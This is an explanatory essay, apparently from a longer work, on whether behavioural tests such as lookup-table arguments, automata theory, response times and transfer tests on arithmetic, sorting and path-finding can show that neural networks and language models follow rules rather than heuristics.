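The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that we could know the whole function a system computes and still not know whether the system is intelligent. His example was a machine designed to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. If the test lasts an hour, there are only finitely many conversations the two could type. Block imagined programmers who write out and store every conversation in which the machine's part is sensible. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

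The machine converses as well as its programmers would, but only by looking things up. Block concluded that intelligence depends on both a system's behaviour and how the system produces it. The stored table of 10,000 sums is a small machine of the same kind. Freeborn (2026) notes in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that some critics now call language models "blockheads" because they think the models imitate competence without grasping meaning.

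Block knew that nobody could build his machine, because it would need to store more conversations than there are particles in the universe. His conclusion about the concept of intelligence requires only that the machine be possible in principle, but the storage requirement matters a great deal when asking whether an actual network might be a lookup table.

### Moore's experiments on finite machines

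The mathematician Edward Moore asked in 1956 what experiments on inputs and outputs can reveal about the inside of a machine with finitely many states. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) sets out the framework. Each state has an output, and each input symbol moves the machine from its current state to exactly one next state. The experimenter enters a sequence of symbols, observes the outputs and has no other access to the machine.

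Moore showed that if the experimenter doesn't know how many states a machine has, no finite experiment can identify it. For any such experiment, some larger machine would give the same outputs throughout and different ones later. Quus has the same structure, since it matches addition on every input tested so far and differs on larger ones.

A limit on the number of states removes this difficulty. Take two machines with at most n states each, and sort all their states, up to 2n in total, into groups with the same output. Then split the groups according to the outputs that follow one input, then two inputs, and so on. If a round splits no group, no later round will either. Unless every state has the same output, in which case the machines behave identically, there are at least two groups at the start, and there can never be more than 2n. So the splitting stops after at most 2n − 2 inputs, and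 two states that give the same outputs for every input sequence of that length will do so for longer sequences too. An experimenter who can restart the machine therefore only has to try every sequence of that length.

For a machine with two input symbols and eight states, that means 16,384 sequences of 14 inputs. With 100 states it means about 4 × 10⁵⁹ sequences, and even a small network can have far more than 100 activation states. Limiting the number of states makes the task possible, but for a network it is still infeasible in practice without a further assumption about which machines are likely.

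Even a complete record of behaviour doesn't always identify a single machine. One device might have two states and show whether its button has been pressed an even or odd number of times. Another might have four states, count from 0 to 3 repeatedly, and show "even" for 0 and 2 and "odd" for 1 and 3. No sequence of presses can distinguish them, just as no list of sentences can distinguish Quine's two grammars. Calude and colleagues give a less obvious example of two ten-state machines that can each reproduce the other's outputs, although no mapping from either machine's states to the other's also preserves the transitions between states.

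They also prove a result that helps the tester, because it implies that behaviour fixes part of a machine's internal structure. Merging all the states that no input sequence can distinguish gives the smallest machine with the same behaviour, which is unique apart from the names of its states. It follows from their construction that the states of any machine with that behaviour fall into groups, one for each state of the smallest machine, and that its steps lead from group to group as the smallest machine's steps lead from state to state.

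For addition, that part includes the carry. Suppose a machine receives two numbers of any length one column at a time, starting from the right, and must give each digit of the sum before it sees the next column. Its first output should be 5 for both 36 + 59 and 30 + 55. The next column contains 3 and 5 in both sums, but the correct output is 9 for the first sum and 8 for the second. The machine must therefore be in a different state after the first column of each sum, so any machine that adds correctly under these conditions has to keep a record of the carry, whatever its design.

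This argument shows that outputs can reveal something about the processing between input and output. It doesn't establish that the machine follows a rule, because the machine might use different states to record the carry in different columns. It also doesn't apply directly to a transformer that receives the whole sum at once, since the transformer can access earlier columns and needn't store anything about them.

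### Changing the representation and the process together

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about the form of mental images. Some thought that a mental image is stored in a spatial format, like a grid of dots, and others that it consists of propositions, which are abstract, statement-like structures that can be true or false. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not show which view was right, because a change in the processes that use a representation can always offset a change in the representation itself.

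Anderson's construction starts with any theory of how a person gets from a stimulus S to a response. One process, E, encodes S as an internal representation I. Another, T, transforms one representation into another, and a third, D, turns a representation into a response. The person therefore responds with D(T(I)). Now suppose a critic prefers a different kind of representation. The critic needs a function f that pairs each old representation with a new one of its own, and a computable way of reversing it, f⁻¹. The rival theory then has these processes:

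E* = apply E, then f
T* = apply f⁻¹, then T, then f
D* = apply f⁻¹, then D

In the rival theory, the stimulus becomes f(I). T* turns that back into I, transforms it into T(I) and re-encodes the result as f(T(I)). D* then reverses f and applies D, giving the original response, D(T(I)). Because each step in one theory has a counterpart in the other, the rival can also match response times if we may assume that its steps run fast enough.

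Anderson applied this to an experiment by the psychologists Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people judged whether a tilted letter was normal or a mirror image. People took longer when the letter was further from upright, which suggests that they rotate a picture of it in their minds. In a model with pictures, the system turns a grid of 1s and 0s by a small angle at a time until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored grid. In Anderson's alternative, the system has a list of the letter's lines with their lengths and angles. Rotation changes only the angles that give the letter's orientation, so the system can change those numbers a little at a time. It doesn't have to draw the letter, rotate the drawing and describe it again, as the recipe for T* would require if taken literally. Anderson thought that changing a number slowly was no more arbitrary than turning a picture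 slowly.

The same trick works on column addition. Suppose a system represents every digit by 9 minus that digit, so that 3 stands for 6 and 0 stands for 9. Its table of digit sums must then list 3 + 0 as 4 with a carry, which encodes 6 + 9 = 15. The system will give the same answers as ordinary column addition, by the same sequence of steps. By Buller's definition the two systems are even strongly equivalent, since their intermediate states correspond one to one. Anderson accepted this consequence and agreed with the feeling that the difference between two such models is almost meaningless.

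His proof therefore matters less to the dispute about rules and heuristics than it first seems. It shows that we can't tell from behaviour which code a system uses when it applies a procedure, but whether a network has learned to add doesn't depend on whether it stores 6 as 6 or as 3. The proof is more troubling if a single step can be very complicated. If the code gives every number an arbitrary symbol and all of addition counts as one step, a system could carry out that step by decoding the symbols and adding, or by looking up the answer in a table. Anderson's equations hold in both cases because they specify only the result of each step.

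Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusion. He listed five fallacies, including the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. No such function exists when one representation discards information that the other keeps. For example, a coarse grid might represent two slightly different letters identically, while a list of exact lengths would keep them apart, so people who used the grid would confuse letters that people who used the list could distinguish. Anderson had himself stated the condition that such a function must exist, and thought that the main theories of imagery met it. Hayes-Roth also denied that a model deserves equal belief just because it can account for the data, which is a fair objection to any rival built only to copy another theory's predictions.

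Anderson answered his two main critics, Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn, in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). Pylyshyn looked back on the dispute in *Rules and Representations* (1988), where he described two theories that predict exactly the same response times. One only calculates the time from an equation, while in the other the time corresponds to the number of operations the mind performs. He thought any psychologist would prefer the second, and that this preference is ordinary scientific practice. He also insisted that a claim about mechanism can be true or false even if nobody yet knows how to test it.

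This criterion works only if we know which operations are basic. A computer can change an angle from 120 degrees to 0 in one operation, so we can't use the number of operations to choose between pictures and propositions until we know what the mind can do in a single step. Pylyshyn recognised this, and distinguished a system's fixed architecture from the rules and representations it uses. Psychologists have to discover the mind's architecture, whereas the designers of an artificial network already know its basic operations.

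Anderson didn't think his result should discourage anyone from building models. A model with many equivalents can still make false predictions, and evidence against it counts against all its equivalents. He also thought that looking directly at the brain's representations would settle the matter, but that this was unlikely to be possible. Researchers can look directly at a network's activations, but they face a similar difficulty because, without restrictions on how they match activations to variables, they can match any network to any algorithm.

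### Response times, reports and clocks

Pylyshyn hoped that response times, errors and people's reports of their own thinking would help us choose between algorithms. Buller argues that none of this evidence can do so unless we know how computational steps correspond to states of the brain.

His point about errors follows from the definition of weak equivalence. Theories that are weakly equivalent to a person predict all of her mistakes, so those mistakes cannot favour one theory over another. Errors can still help decide between theories that predict different errors, which is the case Marr had in mind.

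The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found in 1977 that people's reports about their own behaviour often left out things that had demonstrably influenced it. People who had only read a description of the experiments guessed the same explanations that the participants gave, which suggests that the participants were guessing too. Other psychologists disputed how far this extends to deliberate, step-by-step thinking. Buller argues more generally that even an accurate report is too coarse to identify the algorithm. Someone who says "I carried the 1" has not described the elementary steps by which she did it, and many different algorithms could include carrying the 1.

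Suppose people's response times are longer for 36 + 59, which requires a carry, than for 32 + 51. Under one theory, the sum with a carry needs more steps, and under another it needs fewer. The times seem to favour the first theory, but we can't predict a time from the number of steps without knowing how long each step takes. If the same computational step can correspond to different kinds of brain process on different occasions, a defender of the second theory can always say that the longer series of steps ran on faster neurons. This excuse looks absurd when the experiment is repeated, but Buller thinks that is only because we already assume a stable link between types of step and types of brain state. With such a link, a problem that requires all the steps of another plus some extra ones must take longer. If the two problems involve entirely different steps, we also need to know how long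 each type of step takes.

Buller thinks that psychologists' use of response times commits them to the link, and that they should study algorithms and brains together. He doesn't conclude that they should give up on response times. He also rejects the shortcut of choosing the simplest algorithm. In a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg, people saw a list of up to six digits and then decided whether a given digit had been on it. Their response times rose with the length of the list but didn't depend on where the digit had appeared in it, which suggests that they searched the whole list even after finding a match. If the mind is this inefficient at a basic task, the simplest algorithm may well not be the one it uses.

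*On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) puts similar arguments about models of the brain into formal logic. Guest and Martin found researchers reasoning roughly as follows: if a model's outputs correlate with human behaviour or brain activity, the model does what humans do; this model's outputs correlate; so it does what humans do. The argument is valid, but its first premise is false. Researchers can reasonably believe the reverse, that a model which does what humans do will correlate with human data, but the conclusion doesn't follow from that premise. Drawing it would be like inferring that someone has flu because flu causes a fever and the person has a fever.

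Guest and Martin compare two clocks with identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Both tell the time, but opening one doesn't show how the other works. They also point out that researchers are inconsistent in applying the premise that a model works as humans do if it matches human performance. If that premise were true, matching human performance should also guarantee that a model isn't fooled by image changes no human would notice, yet such changes make some networks label a panda as a gibbon. Researchers who find that a model fails in this way usually adjust it instead of giving up the claim that it matched human performance.

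The same fallacy occurs when someone infers that a network follows the rule for addition because it adds correctly. But a deductively invalid argument can still offer good evidence, and Guest and Martin accept that data can test and support a theory about mechanism. How strongly the data support a theory depends on what the alternatives predict. Right answers to sums of numbers below 100 cannot favour column addition over the 500 cues. But if column addition would get nearly all of some harder sums right and a set of heuristics only one in twenty, a single correct answer to one of those sums favours column addition by almost 20 to 1.

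### How large a table would have to be

Block's machine and the stored table of sums need memory in proportion to the number of possible inputs. There are 10ⁿ numbers with up to n digits, so a table for adding two of them needs 10²ⁿ entries. For numbers with up to three digits, that is one million entries, well within the capacity of a large network. Freeborn describes experiments in which networks with millions of weights learned to reproduce completely random labels, which they could do only by storing them. A network that correctly adds every pair of numbers with up to three digits could therefore, in principle, have memorised all the sums.

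A table of the sums of all pairs of twenty-digit numbers needs 10⁴⁰ entries. Even if a network with ten trillion weights could store a whole sum in each one, it would have room for only one entry in every 10²⁷. The chance that it had stored a randomly chosen sum would be negligible, so even a few correct answers to random twenty-digit sums would rule out a table. The sums have to be random because a much smaller table could cover the ones that people commonly write down.

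Even if a network can't be using a table, it could be using heuristics rather than column addition. For example, a system for twenty-digit sums could have a separate list of cues for each column. The cues depend on the two digits in that column and on whether the digits in each of the three columns to its right add up to 10 or more, exactly 9, or 8 or less. That is usually enough to tell whether a carry will arrive, because a column that adds up to 10 or more always sends one, a column that adds up to 8 or less never does, and a column that adds up to 9 passes on whatever it receives. If all three columns add up to 9, the system defaults to no carry.

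With 100 pairs of digits and 27 combinations for the neighbouring columns, each column needs 2,700 cues, so the whole system needs about 54,000. It gets more than 99 per cent of random twenty-digit sums right, failing only when a carry has to travel through three or more columns whose digits add up to 9. For example, it gives 90,002 instead of 100,002 for 44,447 + 55,555. A tester who tried 50 random sums would more likely than not see no errors.

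Real networks can also compress their data without finding a single general formula. Freeborn trained a small network with 697 adjustable numbers on 262,144 points that described a landscape with a peak and a crater. The network could not have stored so many points separately. It learned a surface with roughly the right shape, made of many flat pieces joined at their edges, each a good approximation only in its own region. Freeborn counts a pattern as real if some description of it is shorter than a full list of the data and predicts better than chance, and suggests that networks often capture real patterns in fragments that work locally. On this view, a network that compresses its data is doing the opposite of memorising it, but it may be using a set of heuristics, which can compress data very well.

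### What the arguments prove and what they assume

| Argument | What it establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Kripke's sceptic | Finite use fits many functions, and dispositions alone don't make an answer correct or mistaken | Meaning has to determine what a speaker ought to answer |
| Block's machine | A table can reproduce any behaviour of limited length | Unlimited memory, and someone to fill in the table |
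| Moore's theorems | Experiments can't identify a machine of unknown size, but can identify the behaviour of one with a known maximum number of states | For the positive result, the ability to restart the machine and test it for long enough |
| Anderson's construction | Behaviour can't reveal the code a system uses | An invertible function between the codes, and freedom to choose the processes and their speed |
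| Buller on response times | Times alone can't choose between algorithms with the same outputs | No known link between computational steps and physical states |
| Guest and Martin | Matching performance doesn't entail a matching mechanism | Different mechanisms can produce the same performance |

The arguments of Block, Anderson and Buller all concern systems that agree on every input under consideration. Column addition and the 54,000 cues give different answers to some sums, so one well-chosen sum can tell them apart. No sum can separate column addition from the version that stores each digit as 9 minus itself, but both follow the same rule.

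## Tests on unfamiliar inputs

A transfer test presents inputs that differ in a controlled way from the ones in training. The tester keeps the rule the same and changes something a shortcut might depend on, such as the length of the numbers or the symbols for the digits. A system that applies the rule should still answer correctly, while a heuristic should fail wherever its cue no longer predicts the answer. For example, a tester who suspected a system of using the 54,000 cues could give it sums such as 44,447 + 55,555, on which the cues fail.

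To choose such inputs, the tester needs a specific heuristic in mind. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that language models look only one column ahead when they add. They write numbers from left to right, so they must choose the first digit of a sum before they write the digits that determine its carry. Looking one column ahead is enough for 147 + 291, where 4 + 9 makes 13 and a carry is certain, but not for 147 + 255, where 4 + 5 makes 9 and the carry depends on the ones column. A model using this heuristic should make errors when the next column adds up to 9, and more errors when there are three or more numbers to add. The language models failed in both situations. Yet a system that looked one column ahead and assumed no carry in doubtful cases would still get about 91 per cent of random three-digit sums right.

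### How much a pass is worth

We can score a test by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a pass if the system uses the rule, divided by the probability of a pass if it uses the heuristic. Suppose a rule-based system passes 95 per cent of the time, allowing for slips. On a test that the heuristic passes 60 per cent of the time, a pass favours the rule by a factor of about 1.6. On a test that the heuristic passes only 5 per cent of the time, the factor is 19. Someone who began 20 per cent confident that the system uses the rule should be about 28 per cent confident after a pass on the first test, or 83 per cent after a pass on the second.

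On the easier test, the rule-based system fails 5 per cent of the time and the heuristic system 40 per cent, so a failure favours the heuristic by 8 to 1. Failing a test can therefore be fairly strong evidence against a rule even when passing it would be only weak evidence for one.

Repeating an easy test adds less evidence than it seems to, because the passes are not independent. Ten independent passes that each favoured the rule by 1.6 to 1 would together favour it by about 100 to 1. But the system with 500 cues gets every sum of numbers below 100 right, so even a thousand passes on such sums would not favour the rule over that system.

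The philosopher Deborah Mayo makes a similar demand with her notion of a severe test. Her minimum requirement, stated in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (Mayo, 2026), is that data agreeing with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of exposing the claim's flaws. She also denies that a claim is supported merely because it predicts the data better than one rival. This is a useful warning about likelihood ratios, which compare only two hypotheses at a time. Correct answers to random twenty-digit sums can rule out a stored table, but they hardly favour column addition over the 54,000 cues. A severe test needs a high ratio against every plausible rival, and nobody has a complete list of rivals for a real network.

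Mayo's example comes from the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues. People and image-recognition networks learn to sort objects into categories that depend on how the parts are arranged. Both do well on new objects until the experimenter keeps the same parts but swaps which is above and which is below. People then change their answer, but the networks don't, because they had been using the parts alone. More tests with the original arrangements would not have revealed this, however many were run.

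In a reply to Mayo, Bowers makes the same complaint about Centaur, a language model that predicts human behaviour in psychology experiments. Centaur did better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments, but only on held-back data from those experiments. When Bowers and his colleagues changed the materials, Centaur often recalled 256 digits in a memory task where people manage about seven.

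### Longer sums

Tests of addition often vary the length of the numbers, because the rule determines the correct answer at any length. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher trained small open models on sums up to a certain length and then tested them on longer ones. The end of each model's name shows roughly how many weights it has, so Lucie-7B has about seven billion. The last three columns show the percentage of sums that each model got exactly right.

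| Model | Longest numbers in training | Familiar lengths | 1 or 2 digits longer | 3 or 4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column labels | 20 digits | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |

Barman and colleagues take the collapse as a sign that the models had not learned the rule. They would expect a system that had learned it to get worse gradually as it reached the limits of its memory or precision.

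The last row complicates this conclusion, because adding column labels raised accuracy on the longest numbers from 0 to 34 per cent. The labels mark which digits belong together but contain no instructions for adding or carrying, so part of the original failure came from lining up the digits rather than adding them. The researchers accept that their length tests do not separate the ability to represent long numbers from the ability to apply the procedure to them.

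They also examined the activations of Llama-3.2-1B with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the activations to find out what they contain. At the point where the answer begins, the probe recovered the last digit of the first number 87 per cent of the time and that of the second 98 per cent of the time. It recovered the last digit of the sum only 12.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Extra training on the structure of numbers raised that figure to 85 per cent, but the model still failed on longer sums. The original model must sometimes have worked out the last digit, since it answered 94 per cent of sums of familiar length correctly, but the digit was not present at that point in a form this kind of probe could read.

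### Failures that may be performance limits

People fail on long inputs too. "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit escaped" is grammatical, but most listeners lose track of who did what. Linguists usually attribute this to memory rather than to English speakers lacking the rule for relative clauses. Griffiths and colleagues point out that the same explanation may apply to some neural network failures.

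The defence is too easy to make if it can excuse any failure. It becomes testable once someone names the missing resource, because a tester can then supply it and check whether the errors go away. For example, people can usually work out that the mouse escaped if they are allowed to write the sentence down and add brackets.

In one experiment, Barman and colleagues gave a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 1,000 problems that combined up to five simple operations, such as doubling and subtracting, with the steps numbered in the prompt. The model got 99.6 per cent of the individual calculations right when they came one at a time. It got 27.5 per cent of the full problems right when it had to give only the final result, and 97.2 per cent when it wrote down the intermediate results. The model could therefore apply the steps, and the low score reflected a limit on how much it could do before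 answering. But writing down intermediate results may also let a model use a different procedure from the one it uses when it answers immediately.

The shape of the decline is a less reliable guide. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) reports that T5, a small language model, solved block-stacking puzzles of the sizes it had trained on and got gradually worse on larger ones. The paper treats this as consistent with a genuine rule. It uses the same reasoning as Barman and colleagues, but reaches the opposite verdict on its own model.

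A heuristic can decline gradually as well. Suppose the system with 54,000 cues used the same 2,700 cues at every column, however long the number. Longer numbers contain more of the long carries it gets wrong, so its accuracy on random sums would fall from about 99 per cent at 20 digits to 96 per cent at 100 and 64 per cent at 1,000. A rule-based system can also fail suddenly. For example, a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display adds perfectly until the answer needs a ninth digit.

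Some networks do succeed on inputs longer than those they were trained on. Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, built a transformer with only 280 adjustable numbers that evaluates logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)". Each pass through the network simplifies one level of the expression. After training on expressions one or two levels deep, it evaluated expressions of any length without error, and variants of the design scored 100 per cent on other standard tests of length, including modular arithmetic. The researchers also proved that the construction is correct, which is much better evidence for a rule than a test score. However, they designed it for this kind of problem, so the result shows that a network can learn such a rule but not that general language models do.

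### Long sums in large commercial models

Results from models with a few billion weights may not hold for the systems most people use. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested several large commercial models in *AI-rithmetic*, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits, with 100 sums at each length, and write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

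One version of Gemini did much better because it could run code, and it usually wrote a short Python program to do the sum. The system as a whole applies the rule for addition, but Python is the part that applies it, so a behavioural test of a model with tools tests the model and the tools together.

Some of the errors look like slips in a procedure the models otherwise follow correctly. Many occurred where a column adds up to 9 or 10, so that a small misjudgement decides whether there is a carry. The researchers call these columns close carries. The errors at close carries were roughly independent, so if a model gets each one wrong with probability p, it gets a sum with n of them right with probability of about (1 − p)ⁿ. A random sum of two 100-digit numbers has about 19 close carries, so if p is 2 per cent, the probability of a correct answer is about 68 per cent.

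This fits a performance limit, since the same step seems to fail at a steady rate wherever it occurs, but it doesn't fit a performance limit on the school method very well. A child who forgets to carry should forget about as often when a column adds up to 17 as when it adds up to 10, yet the models' carrying errors were concentrated in columns adding up to 9 or 10. That suggests the models estimate whether a carry is coming, which is closer to the one-column lookahead than to working from right to left. They may apply this estimate in the same way at every column, which would make the mechanism a heuristic that is general across columns.

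The three models date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The accuracy figures therefore don't describe the best systems of late 2026, whose errors may not cluster at close carries.

### Networks with the same score

Transfer tests matter most when systems are indistinguishable on familiar inputs. For example, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained many small transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. The networks had the same design and saw the same data in the same order, and differed only in their random starting weights. All of them learned to sort lists of 16 perfectly, but only some could also sort much longer lists.

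This difference in behaviour matched a difference in the networks' internal workings. Each network had two attention layers, the parts of a transformer that let one position draw on information from others. With the second layer removed, some networks still got every list right, while the rest got almost none right. The networks that relied on both layers were the ones that coped with longer lists. Small changes in the size of the starting weights were enough to determine which type nearly every network became.

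The networks that used one layer had trouble telling close numbers apart. They failed on shuffled runs of consecutive numbers, such as 41 to 56, even at the familiar length of 16. Random lists of 16 almost never consist of consecutive numbers. But as lists get longer, the gaps between neighbouring values shrink, and once a list contains every number the network can take as input, every gap is 1. The test on longer lists therefore largely tested how the networks handled small gaps, and a tester who knew of the weakness could have exposed it without lengthening the lists.

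The result was reversed on another task, finding the smallest number in a list, where networks that used one layer coped better with longer lists than those that used two. The networks that used two layers got worse when many numbers were close to the smallest, which happens more often in long lists, but they handled repeated numbers better. Success on long lists was therefore a sign of the more thorough method in sorting but not in this task. Length is only a proxy for the inputs on which a mechanism fails, and those inputs differ between mechanisms.

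Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, found that the same network could pass one transfer test and fail another. They trained eight-layer transformers to find shortest paths between points on a grid with some connections blocked. The networks first saw random walks on all the maps, which taught them the layouts, and then learned shortest paths on only one map. On the other maps, the networks found a shortest path more than 90 per cent of the time when the path was no longer than those in training, but they did much worse on longer paths.

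The network may do worse on long paths because they give it more chances to make a mistake. To test this, Tong and colleagues split each long path into two halves of familiar length and gave the network each half as a separate problem.

| Length of path | Both halves right | Whole path right, if both halves are | Whole path right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 30 steps | 84.6% | 81.1% | 77.4% |
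| 31 to 40 steps | 79.6% | 58.9% | 53.0% |

The halves of the paths became only a little harder for the network to solve. If it had kept joining them as reliably as before, it would have solved about 71 per cent of the longest paths, so roughly three quarters of the loss came from joining. Unfamiliarity with long outputs is an unlikely cause, because the random walks were longer than any of the paths and better strategies for generating answers didn't fix the problem.

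Success on the new maps rules out memorised routes. It is weaker evidence against a heuristic such as "head towards the goal and go around whatever is in the way", which would also work on new maps and get worse over long distances.

### New symbols and reversed sums

Tests can also keep the rule and remove the cues by changing the vocabulary. In their 2018 SCAN test, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks on commands such as "walk twice" and on "jump" by itself. The networks then mostly failed at "jump twice". Later studies used counterfactual tasks, which change the conventions of a familiar problem. For example, GPT-4 did much worse at addition in base 9, where 36 + 58 is 105, than in base 10.

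In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) replaced the ten digits in addition problems with arbitrary symbols. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.8 to 7.5 per cent, GPT-4o's from 93.4 to 9.6, and DeepSeek-V3's from 98.9 to 16.1. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns of familiar digits and have no abstract rule.

A system with a perfect rule for addition could still produce this large fall. Adding two ten-digit numbers in new symbols means reading 20 symbols and writing about ten. A system that added flawlessly but misread or miswrote 8 per cent of the symbols would get the whole answer right about 8 per cent of the time. The test would be more severe if it scored the translation separately from the addition.

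Models trained to reason at length give this explanation some support. With another language model as the judge, Llama-3.1-8B got the digit additions right in 20.4 per cent of ordinary sums and 0.1 per cent of sums in symbols. A version that DeepSeek trained to write out its reasoning scored 45.5 and 39.6 per cent, a much smaller drop. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before it answers, fell from 89.0 to 19.8 per cent, so room to work doesn't explain everything.

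Yan and colleagues also tested whether models give the same answer to A + B and B + A. Some Llama and Qwen models with seven or eight billion weights got one order right and the other wrong in about a fifth of 50,000 pairs. These discrepancies violate the rule for addition, but any inaccurate adder will produce them. Llama-3.1-8B got 43 per cent of sums right, and if its errors had been scattered at random, it would have got exactly one of the two orders right in about half of all pairs. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each sum with some randomness, this model showed the discrepancy at least five times out of ten for 3,232 pairs, but all ten times for only six. Most of the violations therefore look like noise, and they add little to what the error rate already shows. Passing the test wouldn't be informative either, since the 500 cues and a correct stored table both give the same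 answer in either order.

Their third sign of missing rules was that some models did worse on numbers of 4 to 6 digits than on numbers of 8 to 10. They argue that a consistent procedure should never get more accurate as numbers get longer. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5, which processes digits in groups of three, was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. A model can therefore do better on some longer numbers because of how they divide into tokens, whatever method it uses to add.

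A similar difficulty affects tests with unfamiliar programming languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 programming problems. The best models solved all 80 in Python or JavaScript. In five obscure languages that can in principle express the same algorithms, no model solved more than about 11 per cent, even with the manual in the prompt and several chances to correct its program. However, the languages are deliberately difficult, and one uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. An experienced programmer who understood every algorithm might also do badly with only a manual, so the likelihood ratio of a failure could be close to 1. The result does show that the models' programming skill depends heavily on familiar languages, but that could also be true of someone who knows the rules.

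### Writing a formula and using it

A tester can ask a model for the rule itself instead of changing the inputs and hoping that a heuristic fails. Barman and colleagues took 214 school word problems and paired each with another that had the same structure but a different story and numbers. In one problem, Janet collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. In its partner, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic pieces and sells those it doesn't use. The model had to write a general formula for Janet's income, (a − b − c)d, and then apply its own formula to the laboratory.

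Two of Alibaba's models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, did almost equally well when they solved the second problem directly, scoring 91.6 and 90.2 per cent. When they had to use the formula, they scored 86.9 and 72.0 per cent, so the gap between them grew from 1.4 points to about 15. The direct scores did not show this difference in the ability to state and use a formula on request. The smaller model may still apply some general procedure when it solves a problem directly.

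When the researchers raised the largest quantity in each problem to 13 digits, Qwen3-32B's score with its formula fell to 43.5 per cent. It had written 191 correct formulas in each condition, but got the right answer from 181 of them with the original numbers and from only 90 with the huge ones. In a control experiment, the model received the values of the variables but no formula, and scored almost the same on the huge numbers, 45.3 per cent. This suggests that the arithmetic was the obstacle and that the formula made little difference.

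In another experiment, the researchers gave the models a geometrical criterion, such as the condition for three points to lie on one line, and asked 500 yes-or-no questions about it. OLMo-2-32B, an open model, gave the right answer 57.4 per cent of the time but backed it with sound working only 17.6 per cent of the time. Qwen3-32B answered 62.0 per cent correctly, nearly always with sound working. The final scores alone therefore make the two models look much more alike than they are. The correct answer was "yes" for half the questions, so guessing would score 50 per cent, and a single right answer is at most twice as likely from a model following the rule as from one that is guessing.

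The gap between correct answers and correct steps was largest in addition. The prompt gave a recursive procedure: add the last digits and the carry, write down the result digit, remove the last digits, and repeat until nothing is left. The model had to record its position after every step and then give the sum. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those came with a correct record. According to an appendix, no execution was correct even under looser scoring, which is hard to reconcile with the 24. By either count, most of the right answers came without the right steps.

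For 55,900 + 40,560, for example, the model removed the digits correctly at each step but wrote 0 as every digit of the result. Its record led to 100,000, yet it then gave the correct answer, 96,460. Across sums of all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct answers matched the result of its own record. The model was therefore not getting its answers by following the steps it wrote, but we don't know whether it used another rule or a set of heuristics. These experiments used open models with at most 70 billion weights, and the Qwen models had their reasoning mode switched off, so we can't infer from them how the leading models of late 2026 would behave.

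### Networks that pass the classic tests

Transfer tests once seemed to strongly favour symbolic rules because neural networks failed them. Critics said networks lacked compositionality, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways, and productivity, the ability to keep producing new structures. Griffiths and colleagues argue that networks now show both to a degree comparable with people. For example, language models can write a proof in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to appear in their training data. Better ways of encoding position have also greatly improved performance on long inputs.

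This success makes a pass weaker evidence for symbols in human minds, but the same reasoning doesn't directly apply to the networks. A network without built-in symbols might have learned a rule-based mechanism during training, in which case its success isn't evidence of how often heuristic systems pass. Counting the networks as heuristic systems that pass would assume the answer to the question being tested.

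More impressive achievements have the same problem. Machine-checking a proof written by a model shows that the proof is valid, but not how the model found it.

Griffiths and colleagues call for more diagnostic tasks that are sufficiently unlike the training data and fair to both people and machines. They would compare error patterns, response times and confidence as well as accuracy. To estimate well how often heuristics pass a given test, researchers need networks whose mechanism they already know from other evidence. The sorting networks are one example, because removing a layer revealed two ways of getting the same perfect score.

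## Errors, difficulty and processing time

Two systems with the same score may still differ in the mistakes they make, the problems they fail most often and the time they take on each problem. Psychologists have long used this kind of evidence to argue about whether people reason with rules.

### Eight signs of a rule

Smith, Langston and Nisbett (1992), in *The case for rules in reasoning*, proposed eight criteria for deciding whether people use an abstract rule:

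1. They do as well with unfamiliar material as with familiar material.
2. They do as well with abstract material as with concrete material.
3. Early in learning, they apply the rule to exceptions, as children do when they say "goed".
4. They do worse as a problem requires more rules.
5. They do better on a problem if the one before it used the same rule, an effect known as priming.
6. They mention the rule, or parts of it, when they think aloud.
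7. Training on the abstract rule improves their performance on specific problems.
8. Training in a different subject helps them as much as training in the same subject, provided the problems share the rule.

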